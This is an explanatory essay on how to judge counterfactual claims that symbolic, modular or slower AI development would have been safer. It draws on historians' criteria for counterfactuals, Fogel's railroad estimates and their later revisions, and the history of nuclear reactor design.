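# Methods for judging whether an alternative AI development path would have been safer

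## What the question asks and how such claims are tested

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event or choice had been different. Historians use counterfactuals to argue about the causes of wars, and economists use them to put a value on inventions. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use them to argue that the field took a wrong turn. Three such claims are common:

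- AI would have been safer if researchers had gone on building it from explicit symbols and rules.
- AI would have been safer if engineers had assembled it from separate parts with limited tasks.
- AI would have been safer if its developers had moved more slowly.

Symbolic AI applies explicit rules or logic to symbols that people can read. A symbolic program for diagnosing illness might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", along with thousands of others that doctors and programmers wrote by hand. When the program gives a strange answer, someone can trace which rules produced it and rewrite the faulty one. Symbolic AI was the leading approach for several decades after the field began in the 1950s.

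Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, has since taken its place. Engineers feed examples to a large network of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure nudges the numbers until the network's outputs are close to the ones they want. The engineers don't write the rules and can't simply read them off afterwards, because what the network has learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers.

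Modular AI consists of separate parts with limited tasks and defined connections, instead of one general system. A car might have one part that detects pedestrians, another that plans the route and another that works the brakes, each passing a fixed kind of message to the next.

These categories can be combined in different ways. A module can contain hand-written rules or a trained network, and a cautious industry could have developed deep learning slowly. So a person can accept one of the three claims and reject the other two, and evidence for one need not support the others.

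### The parts of a counterfactual

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sums up the complaint that historians pick the turning point arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and arrive at the conclusion they wanted. This is a real danger for AI, because anyone who has always distrusted neural networks can easily imagine a better history without them.

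The political scientist Lebow (2000) argues in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that the complaint proves less than it seems to. Saying that x caused y assumes that, other things being equal, y would not have happened without x. For example, "Deep learning made AI hard to control" implies a claim about AI without deep learning. Anyone who rejected all counterfactuals would therefore have to stop making causal claims too.

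Levy points out, however, that a statement of the form "x is enough to produce y" implies nothing definite about what happens without x. If deep learning is enough to make a powerful system hard to control, a powerful system of another kind might be just as hard to control for a different reason, such as its complexity. It is easy to miss this and assume, after showing that neural networks are opaque, that the alternative would have been transparent.

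A counterfactual starts from an antecedent, the changed event or choice, and relies on a connecting principle, or causal rule, to link it to the claimed result. For a claim about safety, the result must also last, because delaying a danger does not remove it. Any such claim can therefore be tested by asking whether the alternative could have happened, whether it would have had the claimed effect, and whether that effect would have lasted.

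A counterfactual can start from a plausible change and still reach a doubtful conclusion. One example is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president. Gore's victory in the 2000 election takes almost no imagination, as Levy says, because a handful of disputed ballots in Florida would have been enough. It is much harder to determine whether he would have stayed out of Iraq. Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, American intelligence failures and public opinion, and concluded that a Gore administration would probably have gone to war too.

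A second-order counterfactual is the claim that history would later have returned to its actual course despite a change. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, whose work Lebow discusses, think that better weather or communication might have let the Spanish Armada land an army in 1588, and that the army would almost certainly have conquered England. They also think England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was a far less capable ruler with an overstretched empire. The White House adviser McGeorge Bundy made a similar claim when he said that "Pleikus are like streetcars," in that if you miss one, another will be along shortly. He was referring to the 1965 Vietcong attack at Pleiku, which many people regard as a cause of American escalation in Vietnam.

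If funders had withheld money from neural network research in 2010, computers would still have become cheaper, and somebody would probably have tried neural networks again in 2015. The field would have stayed away from them longer if another approach had become locked in, meaning that its early lead reinforced itself, as some economists argue happened with nuclear reactors.

People can also deliberately push history back toward its original course. Lebow has argued that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived 1914, Russia's growing strength would by 1917 have forced Germany to drop its plan for a quick attack on France, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had every reason to fight before it happened. A company that expected to lose its lead under a slower pace of AI development would have had a similar motive to abandon that pace.

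### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

Later writers on method usually start from the checklist of six criteria in Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a collection of essays by political scientists and psychologists.

| Criterion | What the analyst must do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what should follow | "AI would have been safer" is too vague; "fewer people would have died in accidents involving AI by 2025" is clear enough to argue about |
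| Logical consistency, or "cotenability" | Use connecting principles that agree with each other and with the antecedent | A story that keeps computers slow to hold back neural networks cannot give symbolic programs fast ones |
| Historical consistency, or minimal rewrite | Alter as little of the known past as possible | Delaying one product by a year alters less than giving the 1960s a complete theory of common sense |
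| Theoretical consistency | Respect well-established theory | If every firm passes up a profitable technology for twenty years, the story must explain why none broke ranks |
| Statistical consistency | Respect well-established statistical patterns | If large software projects usually run late, large symbolic AI projects would have too |
| Projectability | Draw out predictions and check them against real cases | If readable rules make faults easier to fix, engineers should repair rule-based systems faster than neural networks that do the same job |

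Projectability is probably the most important criterion for AI. Nobody can test a whole history in which symbolic AI kept its lead, but its connecting principle may apply to systems that exist. Levy, who treats the statistical and projectability criteria as parts of theoretical consistency, insists that an argument made up for a single counterfactual, with no implications for other cases, deserves little trust.

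He also adds his own requirement that the chain from antecedent to result should be short, because something unforeseen is more likely to intervene with every further year. The symbolic claim meets this requirement poorly, since it runs from research decisions of the 1970s or 1980s to the present, while a claim about a delay of some months in the 2020s covers much less time. He also says that an analyst should test a counterfactual against its rivals. For example, the analyst should ask whether "symbolic AI would have been safer" is more plausible than "symbolic AI would have led to the same place later".

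Lebow objects that many of the criteria proposed for counterfactuals, including some of these, are too restrictive. He argues that political scientists agree on no laws after fifty years of intensive research, so requiring counterfactuals to follow from established theory would exclude nearly all of them. Statistics don't easily solve this problem. He and Janice Gross Stein found that ideology had influenced the data sets scholars used to test deterrence, both in the cases they included and in those they scored as Western successes. Moreover, the most believable antecedents are accidents, such as an illness or an undelivered message, which no theory of politics predicts. Epidemiologists put arbitrary values for a virus's virulence into their equations to see what difference it would make, and Lebow sees no reason to ask more of historians.

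His own list has eight criteria. He keeps clarity, consistency and the preference for small changes, but on theory he asks only that analysts name the theories or findings they rely on, so that readers can judge for themselves. He admits that the list can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate one.

Lebow's looser standard seems about right for AI, with a reservation. No established law connects a technology's internal design with the harm it does across a whole society, so a strict reading of the theoretical criterion would rule out the question entirely. But parts of the question belong to engineering and can be measured. Researchers can find out, for example, how long a team takes to find and fix a fault in a rule-based program compared with a neural network. On points like that, Lebow's standard accepts too many claims.

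Another worry, which Tetlock and Belkin called disturbing, is that competing camps will each produce the histories that suit them. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, a commentary on the six criteria, Virmajoki (2020) does not find this disturbing and proposes mapping the histories that each theory allows. This is a sensible way to lay out a disagreement, but a reader who wants to know whether symbolic AI would have been safer still has to decide which theory to believe.

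### Plausible worlds and miracle worlds

Lebow distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual, which have different uses. A plausible-world counterfactual changes something that could easily have gone otherwise, and the change must also have a real probability of leading to the claimed result. His example is the murder of Franz Ferdinand. The archduke's procession took a wrong turn in Sarajevo, and his car stopped in front of the bar that the assassin, Gavrilo Princip, had just left. If the cars had kept to the planned route, the archduke would very likely have survived.

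A miracle-world counterfactual changes history in a way that was implausible or even impossible. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have kept the peace after 1945 without nuclear weapons, because both were broadly satisfied with their position and remembered the last war. Lebow classes this as a miracle-world counterfactual. Removing the bomb from history would require changing a century of science and politics, although small changes might have affected when it was invented.

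The distinction between changing when something happens and changing what happens also applies to AI. A slower path requires a change of timing, and it is easy to think of events that would have delayed a particular system by a year. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, starts from a change of about that size, in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the later heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. A world in which neural networks never work would require a miracle, since the mathematics would have to be different. A world in which symbolic AI stayed ahead for a few more decades falls between these two cases. Levy warns that large structural changes of this sort seldom pass the minimal-rewrite test. In his example, whatever made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that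 no one could credit democracy alone with preventing the Cold War.

Miracle worlds can still help an analyst isolate a principle, much as a physicist imagines a surface without friction. Analysts go wrong when they treat one as an alternative history. Mueller went through the actual events of the Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis, to see whether any would have turned out differently without nuclear weapons. But Lebow points out that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would have had little reason to ship conventional missiles to Cuba, so there might have been no crisis to examine. An analyst makes the same mistake by removing deep learning from the history of AI but keeping the present industry, with its budgets, customers and safety researchers.

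Even a small change to history can have other effects that prevent the outcome it was supposed to produce. If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost, it seems reasonable to suppose that he would have answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike. But the same hawkishness might well have led him to send American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Lebow notes that with Fidel Castro gone, there would have been no communist Cuba to receive the missiles.

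### Backtracking

Nixon's case concerns what would have happened after the changed event. It is harder to work out what would have had to be different before it. Reasoning from a changed event to earlier differences is called backtracking. The philosopher David Lewis held that backtracking counterfactuals are usually false (Pruss 2003, *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*). For example, if I dropped this glass now, it would hit the floor a moment later, but yesterday would have been the same.

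Ordinary reasoning is less strict. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, use the example of a smoke alarm set off by somebody cooking bacon. Would there still have been bacon if the alarm had stayed silent? The answer is yes if we imagine that someone had disabled the alarm, but if we imagine only noticing that it was silent, we naturally think that perhaps nobody was cooking.

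The two readings can give very different answers. In Lucas and Kemp's example, somebody cooks bacon with probability 0.9, cooking sets off the alarm with probability 0.9, and nothing else ever does. A silent alarm then means either that nobody cooked bacon, with probability 0.1, or that somebody did without setting it off, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If everything about the day could have gone differently, the chance that there was no bacon is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 per cent. If the day stays as it was except that someone disables the alarm, the chance is zero. Lucas and Kemp tested a model that allows both readings against data from ten experiments, six of them their own, and found that it matched people's judgements better than several rival models.

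Virmajoki makes a related point with an example about breakfast. Whether the author would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen depends on why there was none. The author would have eaten bread if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody had been to the shop, because then there would have been no bread either.

"If symbolic AI had won" is a sentence of this kind. Cheap computing and plentiful digital data helped neural networks overtake symbolic methods, so a history in which they did not overtake them needs some earlier difference, and the possible differences do not all affect safety in the same way. If computing had stayed expensive, all software would have been weaker and fewer organisations could have afforded AI. That world might well have been safer, but the reason would have been expensive chips rather than readable rules. If data had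 stayed scarce because people put less of their lives online, there would have been less data to misuse, whatever method programmers preferred.

If symbolic researchers had made an early breakthrough, such as a reliable way for programs to write their own rules, dangerous abilities might have arrived decades sooner, before anyone was studying the danger. If customers and courts had instead insisted on software that could justify its decisions, that world looks safer. But much of the added safety would come from their insistence, which would also have pushed the makers of neural networks towards safety.

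Virmajoki would say this shouldn't worry someone who makes the symbolic claim very much, because we can simply remove the oatmeal and ask what follows. How the oatmeal would most likely have gone missing is a different question, and asking it could lead to a regress, since those circumstances would have had likely causes too. Lebow disagrees, arguing that surgical counterfactuals are "no more realistic than surgical air strikes".

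Both are right about different claims. To test whether readable rules help people control a machine, we can imagine changing only the rules. But someone who claims that humanity missed a safer history has to say what earlier change would have led to it, and must not credit symbolic AI with the effects of that change.

### Safer than what?

"Safer" has no definite meaning without a specified comparison. One option is to compare the actual world with the alternative at the same date, say 2026. On that basis, symbolic AI might look very safe simply because it could do very little.

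A matched comparison compares two technologies at the same level of ability. This is the fair test of a design, because it separates any safety that comes from readable rules from the harmlessness of a weak system. It is hard to carry out because symbolic programs never came near the general command of language that today's neural networks have. Researchers can match the two only on narrower tasks that both perform, and must then extrapolate a long way to argue that the result would hold for far more capable systems.

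The remaining option is to compare each technology as people would have used it, and here the verdict can flip. Imagine a well-behaved system that makes one serious error in a million decisions, and a cruder one that makes one in a hundred thousand. Decision for decision, the first is ten times safer. But if people trust it with ten billion decisions a year and the crude one with only a hundred million, the good system causes 10,000 serious errors and the bad one 1,000. (The figures are invented, and they leave out whatever good the extra decisions did, which belongs in the account too.)

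The answer can also depend on whose harm is counted. Most people in London or Washington have regarded the Allied victory of 1918 as good, but Lebow observes that it was a disaster for the Jews of Poland, because a German victory would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust.

Controllability can also be confused with safety. A system is controllable if the people responsible for it can predict, correct and stop it, while a path is safer if it leads to less expected harm in the world as a whole. A guided missile and a surveillance network that does exactly what a dictator wants are both highly controllable, but they can do harm. An erratic program may harm nobody if it never leaves a sealed laboratory.

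The symbolic and modular claims assume both that the design makes a system easier to control and that easier control leads to less harm. Evidence for the first assumption is not evidence for the second, and easier control may partly work against safety, because people may give more power to a machine they believe they can stop. The case for slower development depends less on design. Much the same systems might have appeared later, and proponents of a slower path hope researchers and governments would have used the extra time well.

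### Multiplying the links

A claim that depends on several plausible steps can still be probably false, because every step has to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that symbolic AI could have remained the leading approach is 0.5, the probability that it would then have reduced harm is 0.4, and the probability that the reduction would then have lasted until today is 0.5. The probability that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Nobody has measured the real probabilities.

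The remaining probability of 0.9 covers three outcomes: symbolic AI loses its lead anyway (0.5), it keeps the lead but harm does not fall (0.3), or harm falls for a while and then returns (0.1). The 0.5 chance that symbolic AI keeps its lead belongs in the calculation if the claim is that people threw away a real chance. If the claim is only that a world where symbolic AI kept its lead would have been safer, that 0.5 drops out, because a counterfactual takes its starting condition as given, and the figure rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

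Each probability must take the earlier links as given, including how they came about, so backtracking matters here too. If symbolic AI kept its lead because courts demanded explanations, the chance of reduced harm might be 0.8 instead of 0.4, which would double the probability of the whole story from 0.1 to 0.2. An analyst who imagines a different history for each link cannot multiply the estimates to get the probability of the whole story.

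Longer counterfactual stories are less probable. Lebow invents one in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and founds a new artistic style, which weakens romanticism and nationalism and so prevents both world wars. If the story has five links, each with a probability of 50 per cent, its overall probability is about 3 per cent.

Lebow is careful about what he infers from such figures, and people who defend the way AI actually developed should be too. A low probability for one alternative does not show that the actual events were inevitable, let alone that they went well. Someone in 1980 would also have found the actual history of AI wildly improbable if told it step by step. It seems more probable now partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely once it has happened. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, lists this bias among the reasons people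 think their own world is the only possible one. Experiments with experts on the Cuban missile crisis suggest that the wording of the question alone can shift such judgements.

There is also more than one alternative. If six mutually exclusive paths, all safer than the actual one, each had a probability of 0.1, the probability of following one of them would have been 0.6.

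## American railroads: putting a number on a missing technology

In a 1964 book, the economic historian Robert Fogel tested the belief, then common among historians, that the American economy could not have grown as it did without railroads. He estimated how much smaller national income would have been in 1890 if there had been no railroads and people had moved their goods by the best alternatives, which were rivers, canals and horse-drawn wagons. For farm goods, he concluded that the loss was at most 2.7 per cent of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year.

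Fogel was testing a claim about the effect of railroads, so he didn't need to explain how America might have come to lack them. He simply removed them, as Virmajoki does with the oatmeal.

### The social saving

Fogel's measure, which he called the social saving, was the cost of moving the goods of 1890 by the next best means minus the actual cost of moving them. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2013), which shares its title with Fogel's book, gives the freight rates he used. Carrying a ton for a mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon.

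The water rate already includes the drawbacks of boats. Shippers paid only about 0.2 cents, and Fogel added allowances for lost cargo, public spending on waterways, and the extra stocks merchants would have had to hold because boats were slow and rivers froze in winter. Without these additions, water transport would have looked much better than it was.

Suppose a farm lies 5 miles from a railroad station and 25 miles from a river landing, and its market is 500 miles away by rail or 600 by water. (The distances are invented, and loading charges, which are the same on both routes, are left out.) The cost of sending a ton of wheat is:

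- with the railroad, 5 × 23.1 cents + 500 × 0.63 cents = $4.31
- without it, 25 × 23.1 cents + 600 × 0.49 cents = $8.72

The social saving is $4.41 a ton, or $4,410 for a thousand tons. The boat is 21 cents cheaper than the train, so the whole loss comes from hauling the wheat 20 more miles by wagon.

For the country as a whole, Fogel began with long-haul trade from nine Midwestern markets to the East and South, where he put the saving from railroads at $73 million a year. For the shorter journeys from farms to those markets, he estimated extra transport costs without railroads of $94 million for land within 40 miles of navigable water. Beyond 40 miles, he assumed that wagons would have been too expensive for farming to continue, and he counted the land's entire annual rent, $154 million, as lost. The total is $321 million, or 2.7 per cent of a GNP of about $12 billion, and nearly half of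 it depends on the 40-mile rule.

Fogel regarded the total as an upper limit because he assumed that people would keep shipping the same quantities at the higher cost. In the wheat example, a farmer who makes only $2 by sending a ton to market would stop sending it if the cost rose by $4.41, so the loss on that ton would be $2 rather than $4.41.

### Canals that nobody built

Fogel also considered how the alternative to railroads might have improved. Without railroads, investors would have had good reason to keep building canals, so he proposed about 5,000 miles of new ones. They would have brought 70 per cent of the abandoned land within 40 miles of water and, he estimated, removed 30 per cent of the loss on the shorter journeys. He thought people might also have improved country roads, or even introduced motor trucks earlier.

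He was right to do this, because it would be unfair to compare a technology that people spent decades improving with a rival as it stood when they gave up on it. Symbolic AI would have improved after 1985 if it had kept most of the field's money and talent. The danger is that an analyst can assume however much improvement would support their conclusion. Fogel's guess about canals was fairly disciplined, since engineers knew how to dig them and what they cost, but his guess about an early truck was much more speculative.

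The economist Paul David pointed out that Fogel's figures implied a return of more than 50 per cent a year on the new canals. Either people would certainly have built such a profitable system, or Fogel had overrated it. Later work suggests that he overrated it, though the canals would still have been worth building. Donaldson and Hornbeck calculate that they would have brought in $53 million a year against capital costs of $34 million, but would have made up for only 13 per cent of the loss from removing the railroads. A farmer 30 miles from a canal would still have had a long and expensive wagon journey, whereas by 1890 the average haul to a railroad shipping point was about 10 miles. Better roads would have made up for 20 per cent of the loss. Replacing the railroads completely would have required cutting the cost of road haulage from 16.5 cents per ton-mile to between 1 and 2.5 cents.

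Water transport could also have become worse if railroads had never existed. Other economists have argued that boat owners would have charged roughly double without competition from trains. Donaldson and Hornbeck find that this would have raised the loss by 22 per cent. Fogel took his water rates from a time when railroads existed, so he may have underestimated what shipping by water would have cost without them.

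### Measuring the loss through land values

Instead of assuming that land loses all its value at 40 miles from water, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how transport affected land prices. Farmland can't move, so when a county gains cheaper access to buyers, its land should become more valuable. They mapped the country's railroads and waterways, computed the cheapest route between every pair of counties in 1870 and in 1890, and gave each county a score for market access:

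market access = the sum, over all other counties, of population × (trade cost)^(−θ)

The trade cost is 1 plus the shipping cost as a share of the goods' price, and θ, which they set at 3.8, controls how sharply higher costs reduce trade. If shipping adds 10 per cent to the price, the trade cost is 1.1. If losing a railroad raises that to 40 per cent, the trade cost becomes 1.4, and that market counts for only (1.1 ÷ 1.4)^3.8, or about 40 per cent, of what it did before.

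Across 2,327 counties, a 1 per cent rise in market access was associated with a rise of about 1.1 per cent in the value of farmland. Railroad companies may have built lines where land values were about to rise anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. But the result was similar when Donaldson and Hornbeck counted only access to markets more than 100 miles away, which depends much less on local railroad building.

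Removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut market access by 61 per cent in the average county and the total value of farmland by 63.5 per cent, or $5.15 billion. At the interest rate Fogel used, 7.91 per cent, the lost farmland value equals an annual loss of $408 million, or 3.4 per cent of GNP. The version published in 2016 gives 3.2 per cent.

Donaldson and Hornbeck used a different and better method and got nearly the same result as Fogel, but this does not confirm his figure, because both studies looked for the loss in agriculture. All the farmland in the country yielded only 5.35 per cent of GNP, so Donaldson and Hornbeck could not have found a larger loss even if every farm in America had become worthless.

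### A loss ten times as large

Fogel's calculation also assumes that the rest of the economy uses its resources efficiently, so that the last dollar a firm spends on labour or materials produces exactly a dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped this assumption. They found in census records from 1860 to 1880 that manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on inputs per dollar of sales. They infer that obstacles such as market power and difficulty in borrowing kept firms smaller than was efficient.

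A mill that spends $80,000 to make goods worth $100,000 has a surplus of $20,000. If a railroad brings new customers and the mill doubles in size, its surplus rises to $40,000, even though its machinery is no better. If the railroad disappears, so does the extra $20,000, and freight bills won't include that loss. This undermines Fogel's reason for calling his figure an upper limit, which was that people would reduce the loss by shipping less. If the work they give up was worth more than it cost, giving it up makes the loss larger.

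Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, national productivity (here, the value of output minus the cost of inputs) would have been lower in 1890 by an amount equal to 26.7 per cent of national income. This is in addition to the transport savings that Fogel measured. But the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how many people would have lived in the United States without railroads and which parts of the economy were inefficiently small.

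| Population without railroads | Where firms and farms are inefficiently small | Loss of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 66%, which keeps real wages unchanged | Whole economy | 26.7% |
| Falls by 51% | Whole economy | 20% |
| Falls by 33%, roughly the share of immigrants and their children | Whole economy | 14% |
| Stays the same, and workers become poorer | Whole economy | 5.5% |
| Falls enough to keep real wages unchanged | Manufacturing only | 16.5% |
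| Any | Nowhere | 0% |

Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true population response lies between the extremes. They had no detailed records of input spending outside manufacturing, so they assumed that farms and other businesses were as inefficient as the factories in the same county. Their claim that Fogel's figure is too low looks fairly safe if the gaps they measured are real. Even with a fixed population, the combined loss is 5.5 + 2.7 = 8.2 per cent, three times his estimate. The claim that his figure is ten times too low requires much stronger assumptions.

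The largest estimate has a 99 per cent confidence interval of 24.67 to 26.87 per cent. That range is about two percentage points wide, but it covers only uncertainty in measuring the gap between what inputs cost and what they produce. Holding population fixed lowers the estimate to 5.5 per cent, far outside the interval.

They also calculated that if the network had stopped growing in 1880, productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6 per cent lower, about a tenth of the loss from having no railroads at all. So evidence that a technology mattered a great deal doesn't show that a ten-year delay would have mattered nearly as much.

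None of these studies establishes how long the loss would have lasted. They cover only 1890, and they leave out inventions that railroads encouraged or that their absence might have encouraged. Donaldson and Hornbeck suspect that the effect on innovation was the largest of all.

### When the imagined case lies outside the data

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), by the political scientists King and Zeng, offers a way to detect when an answer depends more on assumptions than on evidence, a problem they call model dependence. An analyst with American data could reasonably estimate how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same formula will produce an answer for a rise of 200 points, but the data contain no evidence about a rise that large, and another formula that fits the past equally well may give a completely different answer.

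King and Zeng prove that the scope for such disagreement grows with distance from the data. If two models agree at the centre of the data, then at a distance d from it they can differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × d

where L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes each model can have. If the slopes are at most 3 and 2, the models can differ by no more than 5 at a distance of one unit, but by as much as 50 at a distance of ten.

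King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, check whether the imagined case lies within the range of observed cases. This is easy with one variable. Their example uses hypothetical data on the foreign aid that countries receive after one or three natural disasters in a year. An analyst can estimate the aid after two disasters with some confidence, because it probably lies between the known amounts or not far outside them. An estimate for four disasters depends on how the analyst extends the curve beyond the data.

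With two variables, the convex hull is the area inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around a plot of all the observed cases. A case can lie outside it even if each of its values is ordinary on its own.

For example, suppose we score AI systems from 0 to 10 on how much they rely on hand-written rules and on how wide a range of tasks they can do. Using invented scores, a program that calculates income tax might get 10 for rules and 1 for range, a neural network that reads postcodes 0 and 1, and a modern chatbot 0 and 9. A rubber band around these three points forms a triangle. A system that scores 5 for rules and 4 for range falls inside it. A system that scores 10 for rules and 9 for range falls outside, because although each score appears in the data, no system has both. A symbolic system as versatile as a chatbot would be in that empty corner, so the claim that it would have been easier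 to control is about a system outside the range of the data.

King and Zeng applied the test to research on the effects of democracy, using a data set with several more variables, including infant mortality and openness to trade. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 fell inside the hull because the data included otherwise similar autocracies, but a hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside. They then switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, which gave 5,814 imagined cases, each representing one country in one year. Only 28.4 per cent of these lay inside the hull.

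An imagined case inside the hull can still give a poor answer, because there may be a large gap in the middle of the data. King and Zeng therefore also count how many observed cases lie near the imagined one. When they changed autocracies into partial democracies, 61.8 per cent of the imagined cases were inside the hull, but on average only 4.2 per cent of the data were close by.

Donaldson and Hornbeck made a rougher check of the same kind. Replacing the 1890 network with the 1870 one reduces a county's market access by 51 per cent on average, and by between 41 and 80 per cent for most counties. Removing all railroads reduces it by 61 per cent on average, and by between 36 and 94 per cent for most. Much of the hypothetical change is therefore similar to changes that really happened, but the worst-hit counties have larger losses, and nobody has observed every county losing its railroads at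 once.

Sambanis and Michaelides proposed alternative measures that rely on assumptions about how the data arose. In their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) conceded that their own test may be too cautious if those assumptions are correct. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they have good reason to trust the law of gravity, but nobody has an equally reliable law for how easily people can control software.

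King and Zeng also warn against holding constant something that the cause changes. If we want to know how party loyalty affects voting, we shouldn't compare only people who had the same voting intention five minutes before they entered the booth, since loyalty affects voting mostly by shaping that intention. Holding the population of 1890 fixed raises the same problem, because railroads helped to bring people to America. King and Zeng suggest changing the cause and the factor it affects together where the data allow it.

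### What an AI comparison lacks

Fogel's method needs a measurable outcome, a known substitute and a set of prices. He could measure his outcome in dollars of national income. Deaths and financial losses from AI accidents can also be counted, but the harm many people fear most is a catastrophe caused by losing control of a very capable system. That has never happened, so there is no record for estimating how often any design would lead to it.

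Boats and wagons carried the same kinds of goods as trains in 1890, so the railroad could be compared directly with its substitutes. Symbolic programs and neural networks can be compared this way only on narrow tasks. Fogel could also estimate the cost of canals that were never dug, because similar canals existed. Nobody has built a symbolic program that handles as wide a range of tasks as a chatbot, so there is no similar basis for estimating what one would cost or how it would behave.

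Fogel could use prices to add the costs of slow boats, frozen rivers and lost cargo into one total. The ability to trace a mistake to a particular rule has no market price, although some of its benefits can be measured in hours of work. A researcher could compare a rule-based program for checking tax returns with a neural network that does the same job, and add up the cost of building each one, finding its errors and correcting them. This would reasonably replicate Fogel's calculation, but only for checking tax returns.

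## Nuclear reactors: was a safer design shut out?

Almost all the world's nuclear power stations cool their reactors with ordinary water. Some engineers and economists think that this design, the light-water reactor, became standard because the US Navy wanted engines for submarines in the 1950s, and that better designs never got a fair chance. People who think deep learning was a wrong turn for AI make a similar complaint. The claim about reactors is easier to test, because Britain and Canada built rival designs and ran them for decades.

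There is much better evidence about why light water won than about whether its rivals would have been safer.

### What happens when cooling fails

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In most reactors, a material called the moderator has to slow the neutrons, or the chain reaction dies out. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam.

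A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms still give off energy. Just after a shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or more than 200 megawatts in a large reactor. If nothing removes it, the fuel melts. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the chain reactions had already stopped when the fuel melted.

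| Reactor | Coolant | Moderator | If the coolant escapes or boils away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | The chain reaction stops, but the compact core can start to melt within hours |
| British gas-cooled | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Control rods have to stop the chain reaction, but the graphite soaks up heat and the core warms slowly |
| Canadian heavy-water | Heavy water in pressure tubes | A separate tank of cool heavy water | Power rises until the shutdown systems act, but the tank can absorb some of the leftover heat |
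| Chernobyl type | Ordinary water in pressure tubes | Graphite | Power can surge |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), a review of reactor designs for the US government, explains that heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, while light-water reactors need uranium enriched in the form that splits more easily.

Gas can't boil, so a gas-cooled reactor can't suddenly lose its coolant to steam. An advanced gas-cooled reactor, the later of Britain's two gas-cooled types, also makes only about a thirtieth as much heat per litre of core as a typical light-water reactor, which gives its operators more time to respond. But the hot graphite in its core can burn if air gets in. A light-water reactor needs prompt cooling, but losing its water stops the chain reaction.

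### How light water got its lead

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy. Submarines in the 1940s had to come up regularly for air to run their diesel engines, and a reactor would let them stay underwater. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, had Westinghouse develop a water-cooled reactor and General Electric develop one cooled by liquid metal.

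The Navy had sensible reasons to prefer water. According to a history published by Idaho National Laboratory, where the Navy tested its prototype, helium was hard to obtain and hard to contain. Liquid metal carried heat well but would take longer to develop into a safe system. Water's drawback was the high pressure needed to keep it from boiling.

Rickover was also in a hurry. Engineers usually tested an idea on a small scale, then built a prototype, a demonstration plant, and finally a full-size plant. According to the Idaho National Laboratory history, Rickover skipped these steps and ordered a full-scale prototype. The submarine Nautilus went to sea with a water-cooled reactor in 1955. General Electric's sodium-cooled reactor, used in the submarine Seawolf, was less reliable. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's problems made it easier for the Navy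 to choose water cooling for its later submarines and aircraft carriers.

Rickover had also been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in danger, he proposed using the work for a civilian power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body in charge of nuclear development, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Cowan reports that by the end of 1960, American shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more. By then, Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or started eight power reactors in Europe and the United States.

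The two companies then sold reactors at prices no rival could match, under "turnkey" contracts in which the manufacturer fixed the price in advance and paid for any overrun. For its Oyster Creek station, announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. American power companies ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. In Europe, where France had its own gas-cooled design, the US government subsidised only reactor types already tested in the United States.

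Each new plant made the next one more attractive, because builders and operators learned from experience. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing a second cut it by another 4 per cent. A power company comparing light water with an untried rival would therefore have wanted the rival to start out around 15 per cent cheaper. Orders in Europe and America also reassured buyers on the other side of the Atlantic.

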